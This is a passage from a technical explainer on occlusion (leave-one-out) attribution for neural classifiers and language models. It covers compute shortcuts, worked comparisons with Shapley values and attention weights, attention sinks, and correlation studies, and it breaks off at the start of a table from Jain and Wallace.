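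For a model with $P$ parameters and a document of $n$ sentences with $T$ tokens each, leaving out each sentence in turn takes $n$ runs and $2PTn(n-1)$ operations in total. Liu and colleagues don't count the run on the full input, because the model already computes the answer's probability when it generates the answer. They also ignore the few tokens in the question and answer.

**Reusing keys and values.** In a transformer, each position has a key, which other positions use to calculate their attention weights, and a value, the vector that these weights average. A left-to-right language model blocks attention to later positions, so keys and values depend only on the text up to that point. If we remove sentence 30, those of the first 29 sentences stay the same. We can store them during the run on the full input and recompute only what follows the gap. Removing sentence $i$ then means processing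 $n - i$ sentences, and these add up to

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} 2PT(n-i) = PTn(n-1),$$

which is half the original cost. In practice, Liu and colleagues measured a speedup of about 1.6. Apart from rounding, the scores are identical to those from full runs.

Bidirectional encoders such as BERT have to repeat nearly the whole calculation for each feature, because their positions attend to the text on both sides. Removing the last word changes the first word's vector in the first layer, and therefore its key and value in every layer above. The model could reuse only the first layer's keys and values, which it calculates before attention mixes information between positions, and only if the removal doesn't shift the positions of other words.

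We first score each paragraph by removing it from the document. We then join the fraction $\beta$ of paragraphs with the highest scores into a shorter document and score only their sentences. This assumes that a paragraph's score is close to the sum of its sentences' scores. The "not bad" example showed that this assumption can fail, but on questions from the HotpotQA data set the two had a correlation of 0.97 for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. A few very influential sentences can produce a high correlation even when many small scores fit poorly. The sentence scores are also computed on the shortened document, so they can differ from those for the full document if a discarded paragraph repeated the same information.

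One way to reduce the computation is to have the large model write the answer and a smaller proxy model from the same family calculate how much the answer's probability falls when each part of the input is removed. On HotpotQA, the sentence scores of an 8-billion-parameter Llama correlated at 0.94 with those of the 70-billion-parameter model, and those of a 1-billion-parameter version correlated at 0.88. Proxies from other families were somewhat less accurate. A proxy's scores are direct evidence only about the proxy, so using them for the large model assumes that both depend on the same sentences.

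We can use a smaller proxy model to select the highest-scoring fraction $\alpha$ of the sentences, then rescore only those with the large model. The 8-billion-parameter Llama placed 85% of the large model's most influential sentences among its own top ten. Rescoring corrects the scores of the selected sentences but can't recover influential sentences that the proxy missed.

The table applies the formulas to a model with 70 billion parameters and a document of 40 sentences in ten paragraphs, with 30 tokens per sentence. Each paragraph has $H = 4$ sentences, and the proxy has $P' = 8$ billion parameters. We keep two of the ten paragraphs ($\beta = 0.2$) or ten of the 40 sentences ($\alpha = 0.25$).

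| Method | Operations | In the example (trillions) | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact occlusion | $2PTn(n-1)$ | 6,552 | 1 |
| Reused keys and values | $PTn(n-1)$ | 3,276 | 2 |
| Groups first | $2PTn\left[(\beta^2 + \tfrac{1}{H})n - \beta - 1\right]$ | 1,747 | 3.8 |
| Proxy, then pruning | $2PTn\left[(\alpha^2 + \tfrac{P'}{P})n - \alpha - \tfrac{P'}{P}\right]$ | 1,127 | 5.8 |
| Proxy only | $2P'Tn(n-1)$ | 749 | 8.8 |

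Most of these savings multiply when combined. In the example, a 1-billion-parameter proxy that scores groups first and reuses keys and values would be about 525 times as fast as exact occlusion, not counting the proxy's first run on the full document. Liu and colleagues measured speedups of more than 300-fold for their combined methods. At that speed, scoring the document took about a thirtieth as long as the large model took to write the answer.

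### How accurate the shortcuts are

To measure the approximate method's accuracy, Liu and colleagues computed exact scores for about 3,000 questions from three data sets, whose documents averaged 38 to 50 sentences or paragraphs. They used a statistical outlier test to find the features with unusually high exact scores. They then ranked all features by their approximate scores and calculated the average precision, which is 1 if the outliers rank at the top. If a document has two outliers and the approximate method ranks them first and third, the precision is 1/1 at the first outlier and 2/3 at the second, for an average of 0.83. The final score is the mean over all questions.

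This measure suits a user who wants to find the few sentences an answer mostly depends on. It ignores the size of the scores and the order of the remaining sentences, so a method can do well even if it is bad at finding sentences that made the answer less likely.

Liu and colleagues also used the same exact scores to test methods that need less compute. One method added up the attention weights on all of a sentence's tokens over every head and layer. Others used the size of the gradient, the similarity between each sentence and the answer, and ContextCite, which removes random sets of sentences and fits a linear model to the results. With Llama as the large model, none of these offered a better combination of speed and accuracy than AttriBoT on any of the data sets.

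The attention baseline scored about 10 percentage points higher with the 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 than with Llama. It was the only baseline that AttriBoT did not beat at every level of compute. Liu and colleagues call the attention baseline's performance surprisingly good but don't explain it. Summed attention weights may therefore be a useful shortcut for some models but not others, and we can't tell which without computing some exact scores.

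### Reusing work in image networks

For images, the number of runs depends on how far the covering square moves each time. A 16-by-16-pixel square that moves four pixels at a time across a 224-by-224-pixel image takes 2,704 positions, and halving the step roughly quadruples this number. Most pixels stay the same from one run to the next. Nakandala and colleagues used this to speed up convolutional networks, in which each layer computes every value from a small neighbourhood of the layer below.

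They store every layer's output for the original image and, for each position of the square, recompute only the part that changes. If the changed region of a layer's input is $w$ pixels wide, the filter is $k$ pixels wide and the filter moves $s$ pixels at a time, the changed region of the output is

$$w' = \left\lceil \frac{w + k - 1}{s} \right\rceil$$

pixels wide, up to the full width of the output. With a 3-pixel filter that moves one pixel at a time, the 16-pixel square affects a region 18 pixels wide in the first layer, which is less than 1% of the image. In the next layer the region is 20 pixels wide. It takes up a growing share of each layer until it may cover the whole output, so the savings shrink towards the top of the network. By counting operations, Nakandala and colleagues predicted that most of the networks they examined would run two to three times as fast.

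In tests on medical scans and ordinary photographs, the exact version ran up to 5.4 times as fast as batching alone on a standard processor and up to 3.9 times as fast on a graphics processor, both with the network VGG16. With Inception3, a network with many branches, it ran at only 0.7 times the speed of batching alone on the graphics processor. On hardware that is very fast at large calculations, copying the stored values into place can take longer than recomputing them.

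Two approximations increased the speedups to as much as 34.5 times on the standard processor and 16 times on the graphics processor. The first limits how far the changed region may grow. Nakandala and colleagues adjusted this limit to target a similarity of 0.9 between the approximate and exact heatmaps, where 1 means identical. The second moves the square in large steps, then searches again in small steps only where the probability fell most. With steps of 16 and 4 pixels and a quarter of the image searched again, it needs about a third as many runs as searching the whole image in small steps, but it can miss small features during the coarse search.

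Like BERT, vision transformers gain little from this approach because their first attention layer lets every patch affect every other, so hardly any stored output stays valid.

Some developers prefer to replace occlusion altogether. In *Beyond Occlusion*, Krebs, Obdržálek and colleagues (2025) looked for a faster way to explain a prostate-cancer classifier to pathologists. They found a method that was at least ten times as fast and gave explanations of equal quality by the measures they had selected. It is a good replacement for their purpose, but the two methods may still give different scores.

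### Estimating removals from derivatives

A gradient describes how the output responds to very small changes in the input. *Adaptive occlusion sensitivity analysis for visually explaining video recognition networks* (2022) uses it to estimate the effect of covering part of a video without running the network again. If $x'$ is the input with the part covered, the estimate is

$$f(x) - f(x') \approx \nabla f(x) \cdot (x - x').$$

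If a function is linear in each input when the others stay fixed, one gradient is enough to compute the occlusion score of every input. In the earlier example of $x_1x_2x_3$ with inputs 2, 3 and 4, the gradient is (12, 8, 6), and multiplying each entry by its input gives exactly that input's occlusion score, which is 24 for all three.

The gradient estimate can be badly wrong when the output levels off. Suppose a classifier is 99.99% certain, and one word contributes 10 to the log-odds. Removing the word lowers the probability by 0.69, to 0.31, but the gradient predicts a drop of only 0.001. Measuring the change in log-odds instead makes the estimate exact in this example, but large networks are nonlinear in many other places.

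*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this curvature with higher derivatives. The method makes removal gradual by giving each token a number $w_i$ from 0 to 1 that reduces attention to it, with 1 blocking it completely. There are too many higher derivatives to compute each one, so the method takes derivatives along random directions and averages the results.

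The simplest case shows why this works. Suppose the change in the output is $w^\top A w$ for some symmetric matrix $A$. Removing only token $i$ then changes the output by $A_{ii}$. For a vector $g$ of independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, derivatives give us the product $Ag$, and

$$(Ag)_i\, g_i = A_{ii}\, g_i^2 + \sum_{j \neq i} A_{ij}\, g_i g_j.$$

Over many random vectors, the first term averages to $A_{ii}$ and the rest average to zero. Each vector contributes to the estimates for all tokens.

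Liaw and colleagues prove that, if the higher-order effects shrink fast enough, the number of model calls needed for an error proportional to $\varepsilon$ grows as $\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}/\varepsilon$ and doesn't depend on prompt length. They also prove that no algorithm restricted to the same kind of derivative queries can do better by more than a constant factor. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ the expression is about 215, but the constant multiplying it is unknown, so the actual number of calls could be much larger. Each call also takes more compute than a forward pass.

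Liaw and colleagues tested their method on a 1-billion-parameter Llama with a prompt of 12 passages, only one of which contained the answer. They computed exactly the effect of removing that passage and estimated the others. The higher-order effects shrank over the four orders they examined, as the proof requires. They call the experiment minimal and say that exact occlusion may be faster for so few passages, so we don't yet know whether their method saves time on the long prompts they designed it for.

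### When exact occlusion is practical

These estimates again assume 100 trillion operations per second and include no shortcuts.

| Model size | Input | Features | Runs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 million | 512 tokens | every token | 513 | 0.6 seconds |
| 8 billion | 2,000 tokens | 80 sentences | 81 | 26 seconds |
| 8 billion | 2,000 tokens | every token | 2,001 | 11 minutes |
| 70 billion | 1,200 tokens | 40 sentences | 41 | 69 seconds |
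| 70 billion | 100,000 tokens | 4,000 sentences | 4,001 | 6.5 days |

For classifiers of about BERT's size, there is little reason to avoid exact occlusion. Scoring every token in 10,000 texts of 512 tokens would take about 1.6 hours. For models with billions of parameters, scoring every token is reasonable for a few inputs but not for a large test set, though scoring whole sentences remains practical. For models with tens of billions, exact scores are practical for a few dozen sentences or paragraphs. Liu and colleagues, working at this scale, limited Wikipedia pages to ten paragraphs and scientific papers to fewer than 60.

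Reusing keys and values would cut the times for left-to-right models by up to half, but the last row would still be impractical. (The true time there would be longer, because comparing positions takes substantial compute at 100,000 tokens.) For such inputs, we can use an approximate method to find candidates, then run the original model on the full input with each candidate removed in turn. Checking ten candidates takes 11 runs, or about 26 minutes in the last example, and gives exact scores for those ten.

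## What mathematics says each score can and cannot find

How much we can learn about a classifier from an exact leave-one-out score depends on the function the classifier computes, and some functions are small enough to check by hand. In the examples below, we replace a missing feature with zero unless we state another value.

### Features that add up

A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results to a constant:

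$$f(x) = b + \sum_j w_j x_j$$

If we replace $x_i$ with $r_i$, every other term stays the same, so

$$\mathrm{LOO}_i = w_i\,(x_i - r_i).$$

Suppose a lender's classifier adds 0.04 to the log-odds of repayment for every thousand pounds of income. For an applicant who earns £50,000, the score for income is 0.04 × 15 = 0.6 if the replacement value is an average income of £35,000, and 0.04 × 50 = 2.0 if it is zero. Both scores are exact, but they measure the effects of different changes in income. The scores of all features add up to the difference between the output on the full input and the output with every feature set to its replacement value.

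The same holds for any model that adds up separate functions of each feature, however curved those functions are. It no longer holds if we convert the log-odds to a probability, because probability levels off near 0 and 1. Replacing a value with its conditional average also changes the result. In a linear model, $r_i$ is then the value we expect given the other columns, so a column that the others predict perfectly scores zero however large its weight.

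### Redundant and multiplied features

Let the output be the larger of two inputs, $\max(x_1, x_2)$, with both inputs equal to 1. If we remove either input, the output is still 1, so each input has a leave-one-out score of 0. If we remove both, the output falls to 0. Neither score shows that the output depends entirely on the pair. The same can happen when a review calls a film "wonderful" twice.

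Multiplication causes the opposite problem. In the earlier example of $x_1x_2x_3$ with inputs 2, 3 and 4, each score is 24, so the three add up to 72, although the output is 24. Each score is correct by itself, but we can't read the scores as shares of the output.

A non-zero occlusion score proves that the output depends on the feature, at least for the chosen replacement value, but a zero score doesn't rule out dependence.

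Shapley values avoid both problems by averaging each feature's effect over all the orders in which we could add the features to an empty input. With the maximum, whichever input comes first raises the output by 1 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 0.5. With the product, the output stays at zero until we add the last input, and each input comes last in a third of the orders, so each gets 8. The table also gives the effect of adding a feature alone to an empty input.

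| Function | Inputs | Output | Leave-one-out scores | Effect when added alone | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2x_1 + 3x_2$ | 1, 1 | 5 | 2, 3 | 2, 3 | 2, 3 |
| $\max(x_1, x_2)$ | 1, 1 | 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| $x_1x_2x_3$ | 2, 3, 4 | 24 | 24, 24, 24 | 0, 0, 0 | 8, 8, 8 |

A single decomposition explains all three rows. We can write the output on any set of present features as a sum of parts $m(T)$, one for each group $T$ whose members are all present. The product has just one part, 24, which belongs to the group of three. The maximum has a part of 1 for each input and a part of −1 for the pair, which corrects the double counting. In these terms,

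$$\mathrm{LOO}_i = \sum_{T \ni i} m(T), \qquad \mathrm{Shapley}_i = \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{m(T)}{|T|}.$$

Occlusion assigns a group's whole part to each feature in the group, so the sum of the scores counts the 24 from the three-feature product three times. Shapley values divide each part equally among the group's features, so they always sum to the output on the full input minus the output on the empty input.

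Leave-one-out scores answer some questions better than Shapley values do. The function $0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2$ gives each input a Shapley value of 0.5, just as the maximum does, but removing one input halves its output and leaves the maximum unchanged. Leave-one-out scores distinguish the two functions. We therefore need the leave-one-out score to predict what happens if one word disappears from a text, though dividing credit for the output among the words requires something like a Shapley value.

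*Causal Attribution via Activation Patching* (Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) describes both problems in vision transformers. Removing one of several patches with similar evidence makes it look unimportant, while inserting one patch into a blank image fails to reproduce its role in the full picture. The paper's method runs the network on the full image, copies the internal vectors of one patch and its neighbours, and inserts them into a run on a blank image. It does this for about the first two thirds of the layers, so that the vectors have gathered information from the rest of the object but little from the background. The resulting class score is the patch's importance. This score can find redundant patches that deletion misses, but it isn't the effect of that patch's pixels alone, because the copied vectors already contain information from other patches.

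### Removing pairs and groups

The most direct remedy for redundancy is to remove several features at once. For two features, we can compare the joint effect with the separate ones:

$$\mathrm{LOO}_{\{1,2\}} - \mathrm{LOO}_1 - \mathrm{LOO}_2$$

To measure how two features interact, take the drop in output from occluding both together and subtract the drops from occluding each alone. The result is 0 in a linear model. In the maximum it is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1, and a positive value like this means that the features can substitute for each other when both push the output up. For two inputs of the product it is 24 − 24 − 24 = −24, because each input contributes only when the other is present.

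Removing features in pairs reveals only redundancy between two features. If a review contains the same praise three times, removing any two copies still leaves the third, so we have to test triples. A text of 512 tokens has 130,816 pairs and about 22 million triples. On the assumptions used earlier for a classifier with 110 million parameters, testing all single removals takes 0.6 seconds, all pairs about two and a half minutes, and all triples about seven hours, while testing every possible group is infeasible.

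Choosing the groups in advance reduces the number of runs. Twenty sentences form only 190 pairs, and removing every occurrence of a word at once takes one run per distinct word. LIME does this by default when it selects words for removal. Grouping occurrences of the same word catches the repeated "wonderful", but it misses a redundant pair like "wonderful" and "superb" unless we also group synonyms.

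### The same function from different networks

Networks that compute the same function get the same occlusion scores, a property that You et al. call implementation invariance. They show that layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) lacks it. LRP passes the output backwards through the network, dividing it among the inputs of each operation. Under the rule they examine, a multiplication splits its share equally between its two factors. Suppose the product of three features is 24. If a network computes it as $(x_1x_2)x_3$, then $x_3$ receives 12 and the other two receive 6 each. If it computes $x_1(x_2x_3)$, then $x_1$ receives 12 and the other two receive 6 each. In both networks, each feature has a leave-one-out score of 24 and a Shapley value of 8.

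Two networks that compute the same function can have different attention weights. Suppose one network multiplies $2x_1$ and $4x_2$ by fixed attention weights of 0.5 each and adds the results, so its output is $x_1 + 2x_2$. Another applies fixed weights of 0.8 and 0.2 to $1.25x_1$ and $10x_2$, which gives the same output. When both inputs are 1, setting each to 0 in turn gives leave-one-out scores of 1 and 2 in both networks. But the attention weights are equal in the first network, while in the second the less influential feature, $x_1$, gets four times the weight of $x_2$.

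Training can also produce such alternatives. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) cites work by Cui and colleagues on transformers that learn to count tokens. Cui and colleagues found two distinct solutions, one with attention weights that varied with the tokens and another with weights that hardly depended on them.

Implementation invariance has two limits. First, it holds only for networks that give the same output on every input, including the unusual inputs that removal creates. Two networks that agree on all ordinary texts can still get different occlusion scores if they respond differently to a mask token. Second, it applies only when we remove features from the input. Blocking attention to a word, or dropping a patch's vector after encoding, changes a particular internal structure, and another network with the same function may not have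 a corresponding part.

### When attention weights match occlusion

We can work out exactly how the two scores are related in a simple case. Let the output be an average of numbers $u_1$ to $u_n$, weighted by attention:

$$f = \sum_i a_i u_i$$

The vote of token $i$, written $u_i$, is the output the classifier would give if that token received all the attention. The single-layer classifiers that Jain and Wallace describe have this form if we take the log-odds as the output and the output layer is linear. If that layer has weights $\theta$ and constant $b$, then $u_i = \theta \cdot h_i + b$.

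Now delete token $i$, and assume that this leaves the other tokens' votes and softmax inputs unchanged. The remaining weights sum to $1 - a_i$, and the softmax scales them back up to one, so the output becomes

$$f_{\setminus i} = \frac{f - a_i u_i}{1 - a_i}.$$

Subtracting this from $f$ gives the leave-one-out score:

$$\mathrm{LOO}_i = \frac{a_i}{1 - a_i}\,(u_i - f)$$

The attention weight determines the first factor but not the second, which is the distance between the token's vote and the average vote. If three tokens have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and votes of 1, 3 and −5, the output is 0.6 + 0.9 − 0.5 = 1.

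| Token | Attention weight | Vote | Output without it | Leave-one-out score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 3 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| C | 0.1 | −5 | 1.67 | −0.67 |

Token A gets most of the attention, but removing it has no effect because its vote equals the average of the others. Token C gets the least attention but substantially lowers the output, an effect its positive weight doesn't show.

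Attention weights rank tokens by the size of their effects only if no token with a small weight has a vote so far from $f$ that it reverses the order. Such a reversal is possible with three or more tokens, but not with two, because the scores are then $a_1(u_1 - u_2)$ and $a_2(u_2 - u_1)$, whose sizes are proportional to the weights.

The weights would order tokens correctly if every vote lay equally far from $f$. But $f$ is the weighted average, so the weighted deviations $a_i(u_i - f)$ sum to zero, and equal distances would require the votes above $f$ to receive exactly half the attention. A confident classifier is usually far from this balance. Suppose three tokens with weights of 0.3 each vote 1, and a fourth with a weight of 0.1 votes −1. The output is 0.8. Occlusion gives each of the first three tokens a score of 0.09 and the fourth −0.20, so the least-attended token has more than twice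 the effect of any other. Among tokens with the same vote, the weights do give the right order.

Averaging also creates redundancy. If every token's vote is 1, the output stays 1 whichever token we delete, so every leave-one-out score is zero. The attention weights still give each token's share of the output, which occlusion misses here. But the weights would be the same if every vote were zero and the tokens contributed nothing.

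The result again depends on how we remove the token. If we keep its position and weight but set its vote to zero, the score becomes $a_i u_i$, which is 0.6, 0.9 and −0.5 for A, B and C. Attention then ranks the tokens correctly if all votes have the same size. In this example they don't, and B still scores higher than A.

### Gradients and LIME in a small transformer

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau derived formulas for two other explanation methods on a similar model. Theirs is a transformer with one attention layer of several heads and a linear output layer, which classifies a text by the vector at an added marker. With a single head, their formula for the gradient of the output with respect to the vector of token $t$ comes down to

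$$\nabla f = a_t\,\big[\nabla u_t + (u_t - f)\,\nabla s_t\big],$$

where $s_t$ is the token's softmax input. A small change to the token can alter its vote, which is the first term, or the attention it receives, which is the second. Extra attention matters only in proportion to $u_t - f$, the same distance as in the leave-one-out score. The weight $a_t$ multiplies the whole expression, and Lopardo and colleagues suggest that this explains some of the correlation between attention and gradients. They caution that it may not hold in deeper models.

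LIME removes random groups of words and fits a linear model to the outputs. For long texts of distinct words, Lopardo and colleagues prove that its score for token $t$ in a single-head model is approximately

$$\tfrac{3}{2}\,\big(a_t u_t - a^{h}_t u^{h}_t\big).$$

Here $u^h_t$ is the vote that the unknown-word token would have in the same position, and $a^h_t$ is the attention it would receive there if the whole text consisted of such tokens. LIME thus compares a word's weighted vote with that of its replacement. If the two are similar, the word scores near zero, so Lopardo and colleagues call for choosing the replacement's vector carefully.

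Both formulas contain the votes and can be negative, unlike attention weights. In an example review from Lopardo and colleagues, all the methods they compare rate "questionable" as highly significant, but only LIME and the product of gradient and input mark it as negative. Only the attention weights rank "popular" first. Lopardo and colleagues conclude that gradients and LIME can provide more useful information than attention weights.

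The proof covers one layer without skip connections or extra nonlinear steps. Its approximation of LIME also worked well in the paper's experiments on texts with repeated words, though the proof assumes no word repeats. The paper doesn't claim that either formula carries over to deep transformers, where approximation errors could accumulate. It also cites a proof by Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) that attention weights are not Shapley values, but that attention flow does yield them, at least within a layer. Since attention flow is computed from the attention weights alone, these Shapley values divide up a flow of attention, not the classifier's output.

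### Contextualised vectors and bypasses

The formula for $\mathrm{LOO}_i$ assumed that deleting one token leaves the other votes alone. In a classifier whose encoder mixes information between positions, it doesn't. If the remaining votes change from $u_j$ to $u'_j$ and their weights become $a'_j$, the score becomes

$$\mathrm{LOO}_i = \frac{a_i}{1 - a_i}\,(u_i - f) + \sum_{j \neq i}\left(\frac{a_j}{1 - a_i}\,u_j - a'_j u'_j\right).$$

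The added sum can be large even if token $i$ receives almost no attention. In "not good", suppose "not" has an attention weight of 0.05 and a vote of 0, while "good" has a vote of −2 when the encoder processes it after "not" and 3 when the encoder processes it alone. The output is −1.9 with "not" and 3 without it, so the occlusion score of "not" is −4.9. The simple formula would give 0.1. Nearly all of the influence of "not" reaches the output through the vector for "good", which has 95% of the attention.

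*On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) measured how much BERT mixes information from different tokens. They passed 408 examples averaging 58 tokens through the 12-layer model and used gradients to estimate how much each input token contributed to each internal vector. After the first layer, the median contribution of a token to the vector at its own position was 30.6%. This fell to 14.4% after the sixth layer and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, some other token contributed more than the original one at 30% of positions.

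Even so, a trained linear map could identify 93% of the tokens from their last-layer vectors. A vector can therefore retain enough information to identify its original token even when most of its content comes from other tokens.

Residual connections let information bypass attention. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) traces a direct path in language models from a token's initial vector to the output. This path helps predict the next token from the current one alone, such as "Obama" after "Barack". If a classifier bases its decision on the vector at the last word, that word can affect the decision without any attention weight reflecting it. If the classifier uses the vector at an added marker instead, information from the words has to pass through attention at least once. Even then, the weights in one layer don't show what reached the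 marker in earlier layers and was carried forward by the residual connections.

### The size of the value vectors

An attention weight in a transformer multiplies a value vector, so a large weight on a tiny vector contributes almost nothing to the head's output. Elhage and colleagues stress that which positions a head moves information from is separable from what information it moves.

In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) ran BERT on 992 passages from Wikipedia and multiplied each attention weight by the length of the transformed value vector. By weight alone, BERT appeared to concentrate on punctuation and on the special tokens that start and separate passages. Once the vectors' lengths were included, these tokens generally contributed little.

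The rank correlation between attention weight and vector length was −0.69 for the separator token, −0.34 for the start token, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and −0.06 for all other tokens. Short vectors therefore offset large weights mainly at special tokens and punctuation. But among ordinary words, rarer ones tended to have longer vectors (rank correlation 0.75), whereas attention weight had almost no relation to word frequency. Common words therefore tend to contribute less in BERT, which the weights don't show.

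Multiplying the weight by the vector's length is a clear improvement on using the weight alone, but the result is still not a leave-one-out score. A length has no sign, and it doesn't show whether two long vectors point in opposite directions and cancel, or whether a long vector points in a direction that later layers ignore. In the single-layer model we would need the vote, which combines the vector's length with its direction relative to the output layer.

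### Different weights with the same output

Another objection is that different attention weights can give the same head output. In the example with votes of 1, 3 and −5, weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 gave an output of 1. Weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 also give 1, as do weights of 1, 0 and 0. Token A can therefore receive all the attention or only a fifth of it while the head's output stays the same.

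Brunner and colleagues prove that different attention weights can give a head the same output whenever a text has at least two more tokens than a value vector has components, except in extreme cases where one token has nearly all the attention. With $d_s$ tokens and $d_v$ components, the alternative weights can vary in at least $d_s - d_v - 1$ independent directions. BERT's value vectors have 64 components, so a text of 512 tokens leaves at least 447 directions. Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, reply that a head can't produce every possible set of weights, because it computes them from key and query vectors of limited size. They find that the weights are unique more often than the proof suggests, but not always.

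The alternative weights give the same output on this text but define a different function. With weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, deleting B lowers the output by 3 instead of 0.86. The trained model produces one particular set of weights on each input, and those weights affect how the output changes when a token is deleted. Non-uniqueness therefore means that we can't treat the weights as shares of the head's output, but it doesn't make them arbitrary.

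As a remedy, Brunner and colleagues propose effective attention, which removes the part of the attention weights that does not affect the head's output. It equals ordinary attention on texts of up to 64 tokens and differs from it on longer ones. In BERT's middle layers, it removes the peak at the separator token, which agrees with the result from vector lengths. *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability* (2021) notes that effective attention is slower to compute because it requires a matrix decomposition for each of BERT's 144 heads.

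Effective weights can also be negative and need not sum to one. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) objects that this makes them hard to interpret, while Brunner and colleagues suggest that the signs may carry useful information. In our example, the effective weights of A, B and C are 0.03, 0.09 and −0.14, whichever of the three sets of weights we start from. Although these weights are unique, they don't measure the effect of removal. They rank C above B by magnitude, but occluding B has a larger effect than occluding C.

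### Attention sinks

Softmax weights sum to one, so some positions receive weight even when none matches the query well. In trained language models, much of this weight goes to the first token, which is often a marker with no meaning. Xiao and colleagues named such positions attention sinks in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023). According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, the first token sometimes receives 20% to 50% of all attention. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025), Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues measured a share of almost 80% on a typical prompt in a Llama model with 405 billion parameters.

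The first position in a left-to-right model has a structural advantage. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) explains that every later token can attend to the first one, but the first token's own vector never receives information from any other token. Xiao and colleagues trained two 160-million-parameter models, one of them with a special sink token added to every training sample. On long streams of text, the ordinary model needed several early tokens as sinks to keep its predictions stable, while the other needed only the special token.

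Barbero and colleagues examined one attention head of Gemma 7B. The head attends sharply to the previous token when it is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the start marker. The start marker has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe has the longest, so attending to the marker leaves the model's internal vectors nearly unchanged. They argue that attention sinks such as the start marker limit how much information the layers mix. Changing "greatest" to "best" in a prompt had an effect that spread much further through the model when they removed the start marker.

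A sink makes both scores misleading. A weight of 0.8 on a marker without content makes the marker look like the most important token. Occlusion can also make it look important. If the marker's vote is zero, its leave-one-out score in the single-layer formula is $-\frac{0.8}{0.2}f = -4f$, because removing it multiplies every other weight by five. This score is correct in that the model depends on the marker's presence, but the marker provided no evidence about the class, so it makes sense to leave such markers in place when we score the words of a text.

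Dropping the sink from the attention weights and rescaling the rest doesn't change the order of the words within one head, but it can change the order after averaging over heads. Suppose one head gives 0.8 to the sink, 0.15 to word A and 0.05 to word B, and another gives 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The plain averages are 0.23 for A and 0.33 for B, but rescaling each head first changes them to 0.54 and 0.46, which puts A ahead. Sinks also may not always be empty. According to a recent analysis cited in *BOS Summary* (2026), they encode global information that affects what the model generates.

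### What individual heads respond to

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool from the AI company Anthropic for examining attention heads across many texts, and reports further difficulties in a more recent language model, Claude Haiku 3.5. In a text about a trip to Zambia, one head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase, with a weight of 0.87. An earlier head had copied information into the vector at "a" from "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian charity. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. When they substituted each of the other 51 African countries, the median weight was 0.27.

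The head appears to respond to a mismatch between countries. It also did so in simpler tests: in 98% of 185 artificial sentences that listed four cities of a country and one foreign city, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any other city. In the Zambian text, a heatmap of the weights would highlight "a", although the relevant information came from "chikumbuso". To find out whether the model's output depends on either word, we would have to remove each in turn, which Luger and colleagues didn't do.

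Luger and colleagues would like to divide attention layers into units that each do one understandable thing, and they describe four obstacles. First, nobody yet knows what such units look like in general, so researchers study individual heads instead. Second, a single head can do several unrelated jobs. One head they examined links line breaks, the parts of long words, and the two tokens of a year such as 1776. Third, a job may be spread over several heads, although Luger and colleagues have no confirmed example in a real language model. Fourth, even a well-chosen unit may compare tokens in so many ways at once that it is hard to describe. All four obstacles make it doubtful that an average over heads has one meaning.

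They also point out that a head can attend to token A if it is present and otherwise to token B, and that examining one pair of tokens at a time can't detect this. The single-layer formula shows that occlusion can miss it too. Suppose A has a weight of 0.99, B has a weight of 0.01, and both have a vote of 1. If we delete A, all the attention moves to B and the output stays at 1, so A's leave-one-out score is zero. Deleting B doesn't change the output either, so its score is also zero. The attention weight is high for A but low for its substitute, and only removing both tokens together reveals that the output depends on them.

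## Studies that correlate attention with occlusion

The single-layer formula shows that attention weights and leave-one-out scores can rank words differently. To find out how often they do in trained models, researchers compute both scores for every word of an input, correlate the two lists, and report the average correlation over hundreds or thousands of inputs.

Most studies compare rankings, because an attention weight and a change in probability have no common scale. Kendall's tau takes every pair of words and checks whether the two scores put them in the same order:

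$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Kendall's tau is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.4 means that the two scores rank 70% of feature pairs in the same order.

In "slow but wonderful", the attention weights were 0.30, 0.10 and 0.60, and the sizes of the leave-one-out scores were 0.15, 0.10 and 0.65. Both measures rank the words in the same order, so tau is 1. If we keep the minus sign on the score of "slow", that word drops below "but", the two measures order one of the three word pairs differently, and tau falls to 0.33. Attention weights can't be negative, so a study that keeps the signs will tend to find less agreement when some words count against the prediction.

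Spearman's and Pearson's coefficients are also common. Spearman's uses the ranks of the scores, while Pearson's uses the scores themselves, so a few large scores can dominate it. A Pearson correlation of 0.3 does not indicate the same amount of agreement as a tau of 0.3.

### Jain and Wallace's correlations

Jain and Wallace knew of no formal test of the assumption that highly attended words are responsible for the output when they wrote *Attention is not Explanation*. They trained classifiers with a single attention layer on ten data sets, deleted each word in turn and measured the total variation distance between the outputs with and without it. Their leave-one-out scores therefore give the size of the change but not its direction. The table shows the mean tau between these scores and the attention weights for the recurrent encoder. Two figures in a cell are the lowest and highest class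 means.

| Data set | What the model decides | Average length in tokens | Mean tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | whether a sentence from a film review is favourable | 19 | 0.33–0.34 |
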